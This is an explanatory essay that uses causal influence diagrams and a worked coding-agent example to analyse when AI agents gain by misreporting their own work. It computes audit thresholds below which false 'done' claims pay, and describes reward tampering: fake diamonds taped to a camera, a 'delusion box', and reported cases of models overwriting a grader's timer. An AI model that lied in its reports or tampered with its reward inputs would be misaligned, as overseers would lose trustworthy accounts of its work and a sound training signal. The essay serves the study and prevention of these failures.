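# AI agents rewarded on their own reports: a causal analysis of the incentive to misreport

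## How a causal graph shows what an agent can gain from its report

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps. A coding agent reads files, edits them, runs commands and looks at the results. When it finishes, it writes a summary of what it did. The person who set the task often hasn't followed the steps, so the summary becomes the main account of the work, and the score for the work may depend on it too. A *self-report* is any text or score in which an agent describes its own work, such as a closing message, a summary, a status field or a grade it assigns itself. The *judge* is the person, model or program whose verdict on the work sets the agent's reward.

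Self-reports are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In one conversation, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist in time, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only then did the agent discover that its routine discarded every piece of SQL because each one began with a comment.

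These reports come from ordinary use, not training, so we can't tell from the 37% figure what produced the errors. But Yang and colleagues warn that if a judge credits stated success without checking the records, it rewards the report rather than the work, and training on its verdicts may reinforce misreporting.

Training here means reinforcement learning. An agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that whatever earned more reward becomes more likely next time, regardless of how the agent earned it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes how an agent that writes summaries can earn more reward either by writing better summaries or by taking control of the measurement so that it comes out higher. Whether the agent can do the second depends on how the parts of the set-up connect, which a graph can show.

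### The diagram and the model behind it

Influence diagrams date from the 1980s, when they were introduced to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do when training optimizes it for some objective.

A *causal influence diagram* is a directed graph without cycles. Square nodes are decisions, which the agent chooses. Diamonds are utilities, which it maximizes (here, rewards). Circles are chance nodes, which represent everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may causally affect the second. Arrows into a decision are called *information links* and show what the agent can observe when it chooses. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing based on what it observes, and it may involve randomness.

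*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake (decision) to improve a user's fitness (utility). The user's physical activity (chance) affects both fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker (chance). The system can't observe the activity itself, so the only information link runs from the step count to the recommendation.

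The arrows must represent causation, not just correlation. Suppose a judge scores code by running hidden tests and never sees the agent's summary. If the agent is honest, its summaries will agree almost perfectly with the judge's verdicts, since both depend on whether the code works. But changing the summary would not change the verdict, so no arrow belongs between them. Everitt and colleagues make the general point with two diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy, though only the one with the true causal arrows shows the incentives correctly.

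A causal graph shows which variables may affect which others, but not by how much. Calculations require a *structural causal influence model*, a tuple $\langle G, \mathcal{E}, F, P\rangle$ that adds functions and probabilities to the graph $G$. Every node $V$ other than the decision has its own noise variable $\mathcal{E}^V$ in $\mathcal{E}$ and a function in $F$ that computes the node's value from its parents in the graph and that noise variable. The noise variables are independent of each other, and $P$ is their probability distribution. The decision node has a policy $\pi$ instead of a function. Once the policy is fixed, every variable has a definite distribution. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$.

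Many different models fit the same graph. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that causal diagrams leave open both the form of the functions and the distribution of the noise.

### Interventions and the control incentive

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) defines A as a cause of B if an outside intervention that changes A would also change B. In its example, rain affects whether a sprinkler runs, and both affect whether the grass is green. Switching the sprinkler on by hand may change the grass, but not the weather. In the model, the intervention $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged.

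One can now ask whether an agent gains anything by controlling a particular variable $X$. The definition needs a slightly odd hypothetical. Write $X_d$ for the value $X$ would take if the agent decided $d$. Then let the agent make its actual decision, let everything else respond to that decision as usual, but force $X$ to take the value $X_d$. The total reward in this mixed scenario is $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. According to Everitt and colleagues, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ (a control incentive, for short) if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

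$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \,|\, o\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \,|\, o\,]$$

where $o$ stands for what the agent observes when it decides. The inequality has to hold for some alternative decision $d$, a condition that the 2021 definition leaves unstated and Carey and colleagues supply.

The formula means that the agent can influence $X$ and that doing so changes the reward it can get. For example, suppose a recommender system earns reward when a user clicks on the posts it picks, and those posts also shift the user's opinions. The left side of the formula is the expected number of clicks on the posts the system actually shows, if the user held the opinions that some *other* posts would have produced. If that number differs from the ordinary expected number of clicks, shifting opinions is one of the ways the posts earn reward.

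A side effect does not give an agent a control incentive. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, which reliably destroys a neighbor's car too. Holding the car's fate fixed would not change the payout, so its destruction is a side effect. The paper defines intention, which concerns the reasons behind a choice, whereas a control incentive concerns what an optimal policy would gain or lose through a variable, but both have the same graphical test.

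### Reading the incentive off the graph

A graph with one decision admits a control incentive on $X$ exactly when it has a directed path from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model fitting the graph has the incentive. A version of this criterion was already in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), and Everitt and colleagues prove it in both directions.

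For the recommender, the path runs from posts to influenced opinions to clicks, so the graph allows for an incentive to manipulate opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads to them from the posts, so the test rules out an incentive to manipulate them. Everitt and colleagues also use the test to suggest a fix, which is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. No arrow then leads from the influenced opinions to the reward, so the system gains nothing by shifting them.

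The two sides of the formula are equal if the graph has no path from the decision to $X$ or no path from $X$ to any reward. In the first case, $X$ takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so $X_d$ is $X$. In the second, forcing $X$ to a new value doesn't change the reward. This reasoning doesn't depend on the functions or the probabilities, so it holds for every model that fits the graph.

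The proof in the other direction shows only that if a path runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward, at least one model on the graph has an incentive on $X$. The proof uses a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and everything off the path is zero. The optimal policy picks 1 and earns 1. If $X$ is forced to the value it would have had if the agent had picked 0, the nodes below copy that 0 down to the reward, and the agent earns 0. This model therefore has an incentive on $X$, but other models on the same graph may lack one, because a node can ignore one of its inputs or two routes can cancel. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the underlying rule in a footnote, which is that an arrow stands for a possible mechanism that need not be there.

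A missing path is therefore a guarantee, and a present path is a reason to look closer. The guarantee is only as good as the drawing, though. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the causal relationships. They add that this is less of a problem for incentive design than elsewhere, since the relationships often follow from the designers' own choices. Somebody decided whether the summary goes into the judge's prompt, and one can go and look. Arrows that nobody chose are harder. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves makes a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, which could in principle hand a game-playing agent a route to its score that appears in no designer's diagram. (Using such a route to alter what the reward function receives is one form of tampering.)

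The graph also doesn't show how strong each incentive is, so an arrow worth a hundredth of a point looks the same as one worth the whole reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it identifies the incentives a system already has. The definition is about optimal policies, so experiments are needed to determine whether an agent finds and exploits those incentives in a particular training run.

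### Drawing a self-report

Existing diagrams of agents that talk usually make the message the decision. In Ward and colleagues' diagram of a chat, the model sees a prompt and chooses a message, the human's response is a chance node below the message, and the reward depends on the response. For self-reports, it helps to split the message into two nodes. The agent's choice of what to write is the decision node, and the text the judge receives is a chance node just below it. The two can differ because the surrounding software may shorten the text or force it into a template. The split also lets us ask what would happen to the reward if the judge received different text while the agent's choice stayed the same.

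For an agent that has finished its work and now has to describe it, the graph looks like this, with a dotted arrow for the information link:

```
outcome ··> choice of what to write --> self-report --> verdict --> reward
outcome ----------------------------------------------> verdict
```

The chain from the choice of what to write, through the self-report, to the reward is the *report path*. By the criterion, a graph with a report path admits a control incentive on the self-report. Deleting the arrow from self-report to verdict removes this incentive under any judge, provided the text has no other path to the reward. One can also let the self-report influence the verdict but remove the effect of that influence from the training objective. This is the idea behind *path-specific objectives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*).

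A report can also affect the agent's reward by changing what its readers do. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues analyzed a question-answering system whose reward depends on whether its answer proves correct. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may flee and the company may fail. The answer then affects the reward both directly and by changing the outcome it is checked against. Ruling out a path from the report to the reward therefore requires tracing every arrow that leaves the report.

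To see what an agent gains where the path is present, suppose the task has failed, the agent can see this, and it can write either "done" or "not done". The judges considered next all fit the graph above.

A judge that believes the report without checking gives a reward of 1 for "done" and 0 for "not done", so the optimal report is "done". If the agent's choice stays fixed but the text is changed to what the other choice would have produced, the reward drops to 0. The agent therefore has a control incentive on its self-report, and it acts on that incentive by lying when the task is not done.

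A judge who receives the text but ignores it, and rewards only a working result, gives 0 either way, so both sides of the formula are 0. The agent has no incentive to misreport, even though the graph contains the arrow.

Another judge gives a reward of 1 when the text matches the outcome and 0 when it doesn't. The optimal report is now "not done", which earns 1, and swapping the text would reduce the reward to 0. The control incentive is as large as under the credulous judge, but here the agent maximizes its reward by reporting truthfully.

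A control incentive on a self-report means that the report's content affects the reward, but not necessarily that the agent gains by misreporting. That depends on what the evaluator can see and how the evaluator uses it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) draws the evaluator as a separate node, which most such diagrams leave implicit, and makes the reward depend on both the agent's answer and the evaluator's feedback. The agent is rewarded for the true answer if the evaluator observes the truth, and for whatever the evaluator would guess if the truth is hidden. The paper proves that when an evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern an agent can learn, every agent capable enough to stay optimal as conditions shift will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own honest one.

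### More than one decision

The criterion covers a single decision, but a working agent makes many, including how to do the job and then what to write about it. The usual remedy is to study one decision at a time and fix the policy for the later ones. A decision with a fixed policy behaves like any other node with a function, so the graph again has only one decision. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow. Earlier decisions don't need a fixed policy because they have already been made and are part of the background.

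Long tasks have many such paths. *MONA* (2025), a proposal for training agents that act over many steps, applies the criterion to each action in turn. It finds that at every step an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards.

Applied to the agent above, the reduction adds a decision about how to do the work, with an arrow to the outcome. This decision can affect the reward along two paths. One runs from the outcome directly to the verdict. The other runs from the outcome to what the agent later writes, then through the self-report to the verdict. How strongly the work affects the reward along the second path depends on which reporting policy is fixed. Suppose again that the judge is credulous and looks only at the text. If the agent will report truthfully, the judge rewards real success, and good work is worth the effort. If the agent will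 write "done" regardless of the outcome, the quality of the work has no effect on the reward.

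## A coding agent paid on its own summary, worked through in six graphs

In this invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, a coding agent has a bug to fix. It first chooses between full and low effort. Full effort fixes the bug with probability 0.7 and subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward, while low effort fixes it with probability 0.4 and subtracts nothing. The agent then sees whether the fix works and reports either "done" or "not done".

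Four numbers describe everything the agent can do. Let $p$ be the probability that the fix works and $c$ the cost of the effort, so the agent picks either $p=0.7, c=0.1$ or $p=0.4, c=0$. Let $a$ be the probability that it writes "done" after a success, and $b$ the probability that it writes "done" after a failure. A truthful agent has $a=1$ and $b=0$. The probability that the report reads "done" is

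$$P(\text{done}) = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

In all six graphs below, the agent has the same effort options and the same two words to choose from, but what happens to the report differs. "Wording" means the agent's choice of what to write. "Net reward" means expected reward minus the cost of effort, and the best policy maximizes it.

### Graph 1: the judge tests the code and never reads the report

```
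effort --> outcome --> reward
effort --> cost
outcome ··> wording --> report
```

The judge gives a reward of 1 if the fix works. Net reward is $p-c$, which is 0.6 for full effort and 0.4 for low effort, so the agent chooses full effort.

Neither $a$ nor $b$ appears in that expression. The agent earns 0.6 whether it reports truthfully, always writes "done", or writes the opposite of what happened. This graph removes the incentive to lie but gives the agent no incentive to tell the truth, so an agent that overclaimed before training may well still overclaim afterward.

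The design also assumes that the judge can find out whether the code works. People often read summaries because they can't check this, or because checking would take too long.

### Graph 2: the judge believes the report

```
effort --> outcome ··> wording --> report --> reward
effort --> cost
```

Now the judge gives a reward of 1 for "done" and 0 for "not done", and net reward is $pa + (1-p)b - c$. Always writing "done" earns 1 whether or not the code works, so effort only lowers net reward: full effort nets 0.9 and low effort nets 1. The best policy is to use low effort and always claim success, and the claim is false in 60% of runs. A reader learns nothing from the report, since the chance that the code works is 0.4 both before and after reading it.

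If the agent reports truthfully for some unrelated reason, full effort nets $0.7-0.1=0.6$ and low effort nets 0.4, the same as if the judge had tested the code. Since full effort is better when the agent reports truthfully, its slacking results from misreporting.

As the agent moves from honest work to the best policy, its average net reward rises from 0.6 to 1, which would look like progress on a training dashboard. But the share of working fixes drops from 70% to 40%.

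### Graph 3: the judge audits some of the claims

```
effort --> outcome ··> wording --> report --> reward
effort --> cost
outcome --> audit --> reward
report --> audit
```

The judge still pays 1 for "done", but checks each "done" with probability $q$. A false claim that the judge catches earns −4 instead of 1. After a failure, then, writing "done" is worth

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-4) = 1-5q,$$

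and writing "not done" is worth 0. Lying pays as long as $q$ is below 1/5.

The audit also changes how hard the agent works. While lying still raises the agent's expected reward, full effort nets $0.7 + 0.3(1-5q) - 0.1$ and low effort nets $0.4 + 0.6(1-5q)$. Full effort nets more when $0.3(1-5q)$ is less than 0.2, which happens when $q$ is above 1/15.

| Audit probability | Effort | Report after a failure | False reports | Net reward |
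|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/15 | low | "done" | 60% of runs | $1-3q$ |
| 1/15 to 1/5 | full | "done" | 30% of runs | $0.9-1.5q$ |
| above 1/5 | full | "not done" | none | 0.6 |

Restoring good work takes a third of the audit rate needed for truthful reports. Once the judge checks about 7% of claims, the code works 70% of the time, up from 40%, but the agent still reports every failure as "done". Someone who tracks only how often the code works would see a full recovery in the middle row and might conclude that the audits had fixed the problem.

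*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models an agent that submits its reasoning to an auditor, gives the general form of the 1/5 threshold. If an accepted false claim gains $V$ and a detected one loses $L$, lying stops paying when the probability of detection $p_{\text{detect}}$ satisfies

$$p_{\text{detect}}\,(V+L) \ge V,$$

provided an honest report and a misleading one cost the same to write. Here $V=1$ and $L=4$. The detection probability covers both the chance of an audit and the chance that the audit finds the problem, so a judge who misses half of the false claims has to check 2/5 of them. If the judge merely withholds the reward from liars ($L=0$), nothing short of certain detection is enough. A lie that takes extra work to fabricate should be easier to deter. (The condition printed in the paper has the two writing costs the wrong way round for this, though the utilities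 just above it are fine.)

Suppose the audit sometimes fails working code, with probability $f$, because the tests are flaky. A true "done" is then worth $1-5qf$. If the judge audits every claim and a quarter of the audits of good code go wrong, a true "done" is worth −0.25, and the agent does best to write "not done" about code that works. It also has no reason to work hard, since success now earns no more than failure.

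Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked language models how much each part of an input, such as a paragraph or a number in a math problem, had influenced the answer. A verifier then altered some of those parts to see whether the answer changed. With only a few alterations per part, the measurement is noisy, so checking slightly penalizes even truthful claims. If the verifier mostly checks the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid the penalty by calling nothing important. A simulated agent that computed its best report under this rule reported zero influence for 36.9% of the parts. It reported everything truthfully when the verifier chose what to check independently of the report. Making just 10% of the checks independent in this way brought truthful reporting back to about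 98%.

The coding agent's audits also depend on the report, since the judge checks only reports of "done". This works as long as the audits are accurate, because "done" is the report that earns money and an agent gains nothing by falsely reporting failure. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) presents a general model in which each possible report has its own audit probability, and the auditor can adjust those probabilities to the mix of reports that many agents send. A judge who knew that honest full effort succeeds 70% of the time could use this, since a batch of runs all reported as "done" would be suspicious even before anyone checked the files.

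The judge also has to keep auditing when the audits find nothing. Above $q=1/5$ every "done" is true, so a judge who expects honest reports would like to save the resources each check uses. But if the checks stop, lying again earns the agent more than honesty. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), an economics paper in which a government regulates on the basis of reports, therefore has the government commit to an audit probability in advance and set it slightly above the minimum, so that a small error in estimating the value of a lie doesn't make lying worthwhile. In the coding example, raising $q$ from $1/5$ to $1/4$ raises the value an undetected lie must exceed for lying to be worthwhile from 1 to 4/3. A training program can keep such a commitment by drawing a random number, but human reviewers on a budget may find it harder.

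The thresholds apply to an agent that has found its best policy, and a real model may not have found it. Zhang and colleagues also let five commercial language models choose from a menu of reports. When the menu listed the expected payoff of each option, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide factors under the bad audit rule and to report truthfully under the good one. When they got only a description of the rule, they adapted much less. Repeated rounds with feedback on the score, which are closer to training, moved them in the predicted direction, but Zhang and colleagues treat that result only as directional evidence. I expect long training to make a model follow the 1/15 and 1/5 thresholds more reliably than a warning in a prompt would.

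### Graph 4: the judge adds a test to the report

```
effort --> outcome --> test --> reward
effort --> cost
outcome ··> wording --> report --> reward
```

Here the judge gives a reward of 1 for "done" and another 1 if the code passes a test. Working code passes with probability 0.9 and broken code with probability 0.2. The code therefore passes with probability $0.7\cdot 0.9 + 0.3\cdot 0.2 = 0.69$ after full effort and $0.4\cdot 0.9 + 0.6\cdot 0.2 = 0.48$ after low effort.

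An agent that always writes "done" gets a net reward of $1+0.69-0.1=1.59$ with full effort and $1+0.48=1.48$ with low effort. A truthful agent that works hard gets $0.7+0.69-0.1=1.29$. The best policy is therefore to work hard and write "done" every time, which makes 30% of the agent's reports false.

The test reward makes full effort worthwhile, because full effort raises the pass rate by 0.21 and subtracts only 0.1 from the agent's payoff. It doesn't change the incentive to misreport. The judge adds the test reward to the report reward, so reporting "done" earns 1 whether the test passes or fails. Making the test reward ten times larger would not reduce the gain from lying.

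The same test can make the agent honest if the judge uses it to check the claim. Suppose "done" earns 1 when the test passes and −1 when it fails, and "not done" earns 0. After a failure, "done" has an expected reward of $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, so the agent admits the failure. After a success, "done" has an expected reward of $0.9-0.1=0.8$. Full effort nets $0.7\cdot 0.8-0.1=0.46$, against 0.32 for low effort, so the agent also works hard. Both schemes fit the graph above and differ only in the function inside the reward node.

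A language model judge has no such formula written down. It weighs test results and a closing message together, and only experiments (which come later) can show how much the message counts.

### Graph 5: only the agent reads the report

```
effort --> outcome --> final code --> reward
effort --> cost
outcome ··> wording --> note ··> repair decision --> final code
repair decision --> cost
```

Agents on long tasks often leave notes for themselves, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose the report is such a note. A later session of the same agent reads it and, without seeing the outcome directly, decides whether to attempt a repair. Attempting a repair reduces the reward by 0.1. It fixes broken code half the time and leaves working code unchanged. The judge gives a reward of 1 if the final code works.

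With a truthful note, the later session repairs only broken code. A failure is then worth $0.5-0.1=0.4$, and full effort nets $0.7+0.3\cdot 0.4-0.1=0.72$ (low effort nets 0.64). If the note always reads "done", the later session can't tell which code is broken, so it does best to attempt a repair every time, and full effort nets $0.85-0.1-0.1=0.65$. The truthful note is worth the difference of 0.07, which the agent saves by not repairing working code.

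This graph has a chain of arrows from the wording to the reward, so the criterion from the previous section still allows a control incentive on the note. But the chain runs through the agent's own later decision, and nobody else can be fooled along the way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that if every path from a variable to the reward passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else.

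Everitt and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with the system that recommends calories from a step count. Updating the tracker's firmware would give the system more accurate information about the user's steps, which would lead to better recommendations. Getting the user to exercise more would improve fitness directly.

A summary can be informative without being true. If the agent wrote "done" for every failure and "not done" for every success, and the later session read the words that way, the agent would still net 0.72. Training on top of ordinary English makes such a perfect inversion unlikely, but subtler versions are a practical problem. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to keep a running summary for a second, frozen model that acts on it. The paper argues that if the summary only has to help predict what the task needs, the summarizer can do well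 by making up plausible text that happens to correlate with the right answer. For example, a coding agent might report that the login tests failed when it never ran them, but the login code is in fact broken. The later session then makes the right repair because of a false statement. *MaxIM* counters this with a second reward for summaries that stay closely tied to the text they summarize.

The incentive can also be too weak to train on. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes a set-up close to graph 5, in which a session that writes to memory receives the average score of later sessions' answers, plus a smaller reward for valid tool calls. *InfoMem* (2026), which studies agents that read a long document piece by piece, notes that a crisp memory and a cluttered one earn the same reward if both lead to the right answer. The coding example has the same problem, because the final code works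 85% of the time with either the truthful note or the useless one. The 0.07 difference arises only because repairs lower the reward. If the judge counted only working code, the agent would have no reason to write a good note.

All of this depends on the later session pursuing the same reward as the earlier one. If each session had a separate reward, the note would be a message to a different agent. An incentive to seek information can also be harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about what the user wants.

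### Graph 6: a manager reads what the judge ignores

```
effort --> outcome --> reward
effort --> cost
outcome ··> wording --> report --> next job --> later reward
```

The judge is back to testing the code and ignoring the report, as in graph 1. But a manager, human or machine, also reads the report, and gives the agent another job if it says "done". If it says "not done", the job goes elsewhere. Let the next job be worth 0.6, the net reward of an honest job under graph 1. Net reward over both jobs is then

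$$p - c + 0.6\,\big(p\,a+(1-p)\,b\big).$$

Working hard and always writing "done" nets $0.6+0.6=1.2$. Working hard and reporting truthfully nets $0.6+0.42=1.02$. So the agent works hard and always writes "done", which makes 30% of its reports false, even though the judge never sees them. Checking whether the judge's prompt includes the report would not reveal this problem.

The gain from misreporting grows if the manager repeats this after every job. If there is always a 90% chance that another job exists, an agent that always claims success keeps getting work and nets $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$ in total, on average. A truthful agent gets no more work after its first failure and nets $0.6/(1-0.9\cdot 0.7)\approx 1.62$.

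The path matters in training only if the training algorithm adds up rewards over a long run of jobs instead of scoring each job separately. Otherwise, the later reward never reinforces the earlier report.

Managers of this kind exist. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes delegation among language-model agents as handing subtasks to separate instances and getting back only condensed results, so the delegating agent may have little information beyond those reports. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) assigns tasks using a weighted mix of an agent's stated confidence and its past success rate. If those assignments carried reward, an agent could win more of them by overstating its confidence, and it would gain more from doing so if stated confidence had a larger weight.

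In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider registries that list agents' skills, past activity and completion rates, though they doubt that central registries would scale and prefer markets in which agents bid for tasks. If the completion rates come from the agents' own reports, the registry has the same report path as graph 6. They also propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and splitting it into smaller pieces until that is possible. A manager who assigned the next job on verified results would replace the arrow from the report with one from the outcome. Full effort would then net $0.6+0.6\cdot 0.7=1.02$ however the agent described its work, and the false "done" would earn nothing.

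The agent and its manager can also read the same text. Suppose the note from graph 5 is in a progress file that the manager can open. Being truthful to itself is worth 0.07 to the agent, while claiming success after the 30% of jobs that fail is worth $0.3\cdot 0.6=0.18$ through the manager. The agent therefore does better by misleading the manager, even though this makes the note useless to itself.

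### Influence through the work and influence through the wording

An honest agent also controls its report, because when it works hard, the code works more often and the agent reports "done" more often. The test for a control incentive detects this under the credulous judge of graph 2. We fix the reporting policy as truthful and look at the decision about effort. Full effort earns a net reward of 0.6. If we keep full effort and the 0.1 deducted for it, but substitute the report that low effort would have produced, which is "done" only 40% of the time, the net reward falls to $0.4-0.1=0.3$. The two sides of the formula differ, so the honest agent has a control incentive on its report.

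When applied to the decision about effort, the same test flags the honest agent but not the liar that always writes "done". The liar writes the same report after either level of effort, so the swap changes nothing and both sides equal 1.

So a control incentive on the report is not by itself evidence of tampering. In $P(\text{done}) = pa+(1-p)b$, effort changes $p$, which is how often the code works, while wording changes $a$ and $b$, which describe how what the judge is told depends on what happened. Only a change in $a$ or $b$ can count as tampering.

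So the first thing to check is whether an arrow leaves the choice of wording, and the second is how the reward depends on that choice. In the graphs with an outside reader, the factor that multiplies $b$ in the net reward measures this dependence. It is $1-p$ under the credulous judge and under the judge who adds a test, $(1-p)(1-5q)$ with audits, and $0.6(1-p)$ with the manager. When nobody reads the report, it is zero. A positive factor means that lying about failures increases the net reward. Audits make the factor negative only if $q > 1/5$, whereas removing the arrow makes it zero whatever the numbers are. A later section removes the arrow for this same agent.

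Ward and colleagues' definition of intention helps identify what the honest agent is working for. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if some alternative would have been just as good for it, had that alternative been guaranteed to produce the effect. Under graph 2, the truthful agent nets 0.6 by working hard. If low effort were guaranteed to produce the same reports as full effort, it would net 0.7, so the agent would prefer low effort. Getting a "done" report is therefore one of its reasons for working. Under graph 1, low effort with the same guarantee still nets only 0.4, so the report is not one of its reasons.

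The two agents behave identically until somebody intervenes, so an intervention could help tell them apart. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version of their definition, in which one guarantees the effect and sees whether the agent changes its behavior. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of one such agent, it still went to the end of the level, so the coin alone was not its reason for going there. For a coding agent, one could arrange for the judge to receive "done" whatever the agent does, and see whether it still fixes the bug. If it stops working, it was working for the report, but if it continues, it may care about the code or may not have understood that the judge would receive "done" anyway.

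## An agent that fakes what its reward function sees

A judge that reads a report doesn't see the work itself. Any reward function that runs on a camera image, a GPS signal or a log file has the same limitation. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues study what happens when the agent can alter that input. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

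### Fake diamonds

The paper studies the problem in a gridworld, a small board of tiles on which an agent moves one step at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent's camera shows only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward function receives the same picture and bases the reward on the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area.

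Each visit to one of two special tiles adds a fake diamond to the camera's picture, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures that the agent tapes to its lens, since they stay in view wherever it walks. A fifth fake clears the lens. The agent earns the most by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward function counts several diamonds there, although the board has only one and the agent may never have touched it.

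To model this, let $S_t$ be the state of the board at step $t$ and $O_t$ the observation. The paper adds a parameter $\Theta^O_t$, which represents whatever is on the lens and which the agent can modify:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t).$$

The reward depends on the observation, so an action can raise it in two ways:

```
action --> diamond positions -----> observation --> reward
action --> observation parameter --> observation
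```

The agent can affect its reward by pushing a real diamond, which changes the diamond positions, or by taping a fake one, which changes the parameter. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ shows that the agent may have a control incentive on the parameter. On this board it does, because the fakes raise its reward.

Language models have done something similar. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports 6 cheating runs out of 24 on a task about speeding up a piece of code. The methods included overwriting the grader's timer, so that the scoring program receives a faster time for code that is no faster.

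### Which changes count as tampering

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relation between the *task-relevant features* and the input beyond the range the designers intended. A change in a camera's picture isn't tampering by itself, because the picture depends on where the camera points. Using the full state instead of the task-relevant features would miss obvious cases. If an agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture no longer depends on where the diamond is.

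According to a footnote in the paper, one could measure the relation by intervening on the feature and seeing how the input responds. For the coding agent in the previous section, one could break a working fix just before the agent looks at it. If the agent writes "done" with probability $a$ after a success and $b$ after a failure, the intervention lowers the probability of "done" by $a-b$. That difference is 1 for a truthful agent and 0 for one that always writes "done".

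The rest of the gridworld carries over as follows.

| Gridworld | Written report |
|---|---|
| Diamond positions | Whether the bug is fixed |
| What is on the lens | How the wording depends on the outcome ($a$ and $b$) |
| Camera picture | Text the judge receives |
| Reward function | Judge |
| Taping on a fake diamond | Writing "done" after a failure |
| Turning the camera | Choosing the length, order and tone of the summary |

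The camera is accurate until the agent interferes with it, which requires walking to a special tile. A report isn't accurate by default, because the agent chooses every word and can write "done" as easily as "not done".

The intended range is also harder to define for a report. A summary that skips two abandoned attempts may be brief, or it may hide the reason the result is fragile. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a person who approves of a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. Somebody has to decide which omissions are acceptable, because the graph doesn't specify them.

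An agent can also get undeserved reward without tampering. Suppose a judge rewards an agent for the number of files it changes. An agent that needlessly edits fifty files and reports fifty has exploited a bad reward function, but its report is accurate. Tampering with the reward function itself, by rewriting the judge's instructions or the scoring code, is a separate problem. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function is easier to inspect than the relation between the world and its input. A tester can give a judge any text and look at the score, but needs some broken code to test how an agent reports it.

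The effects of some tampering outlast the task in which it happened. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world that stores the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Pushing one block corrupts the reward only until the system writes the next value. The system measures from the original position of the other block, so pushing that one corrupts every later value too. A false closing message is like the first case if the judge reads it once, while a false entry in a project file that judges consult for every later task is closer to the second.

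### When the agent needs the same picture

Everitt and colleagues point out that when an agent and its reward function use the same observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to choose its next actions. An agent that covers its lens with fake diamonds, for example, can't see where it is going. This protection is only partial, because the agent can learn the way to the goal area before it covers the lens, and it needs no further information at its last step.

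In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau had earlier imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and rewrites the agent's observations however the agent specifies. An agent that earns utility by predicting its next observation would use the box to produce a predictable sequence, and so would stop receiving information about the world. A reinforcement learning agent can keep that information, because its observation consists of a reward and other information, and it can set the reward to the maximum of 1 while leaving everything else untouched.

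Their argument also gives a threshold. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box earns at least $P$ on average, while not using it earns at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.6, the agent needs to be about 71% sure that the box exists.

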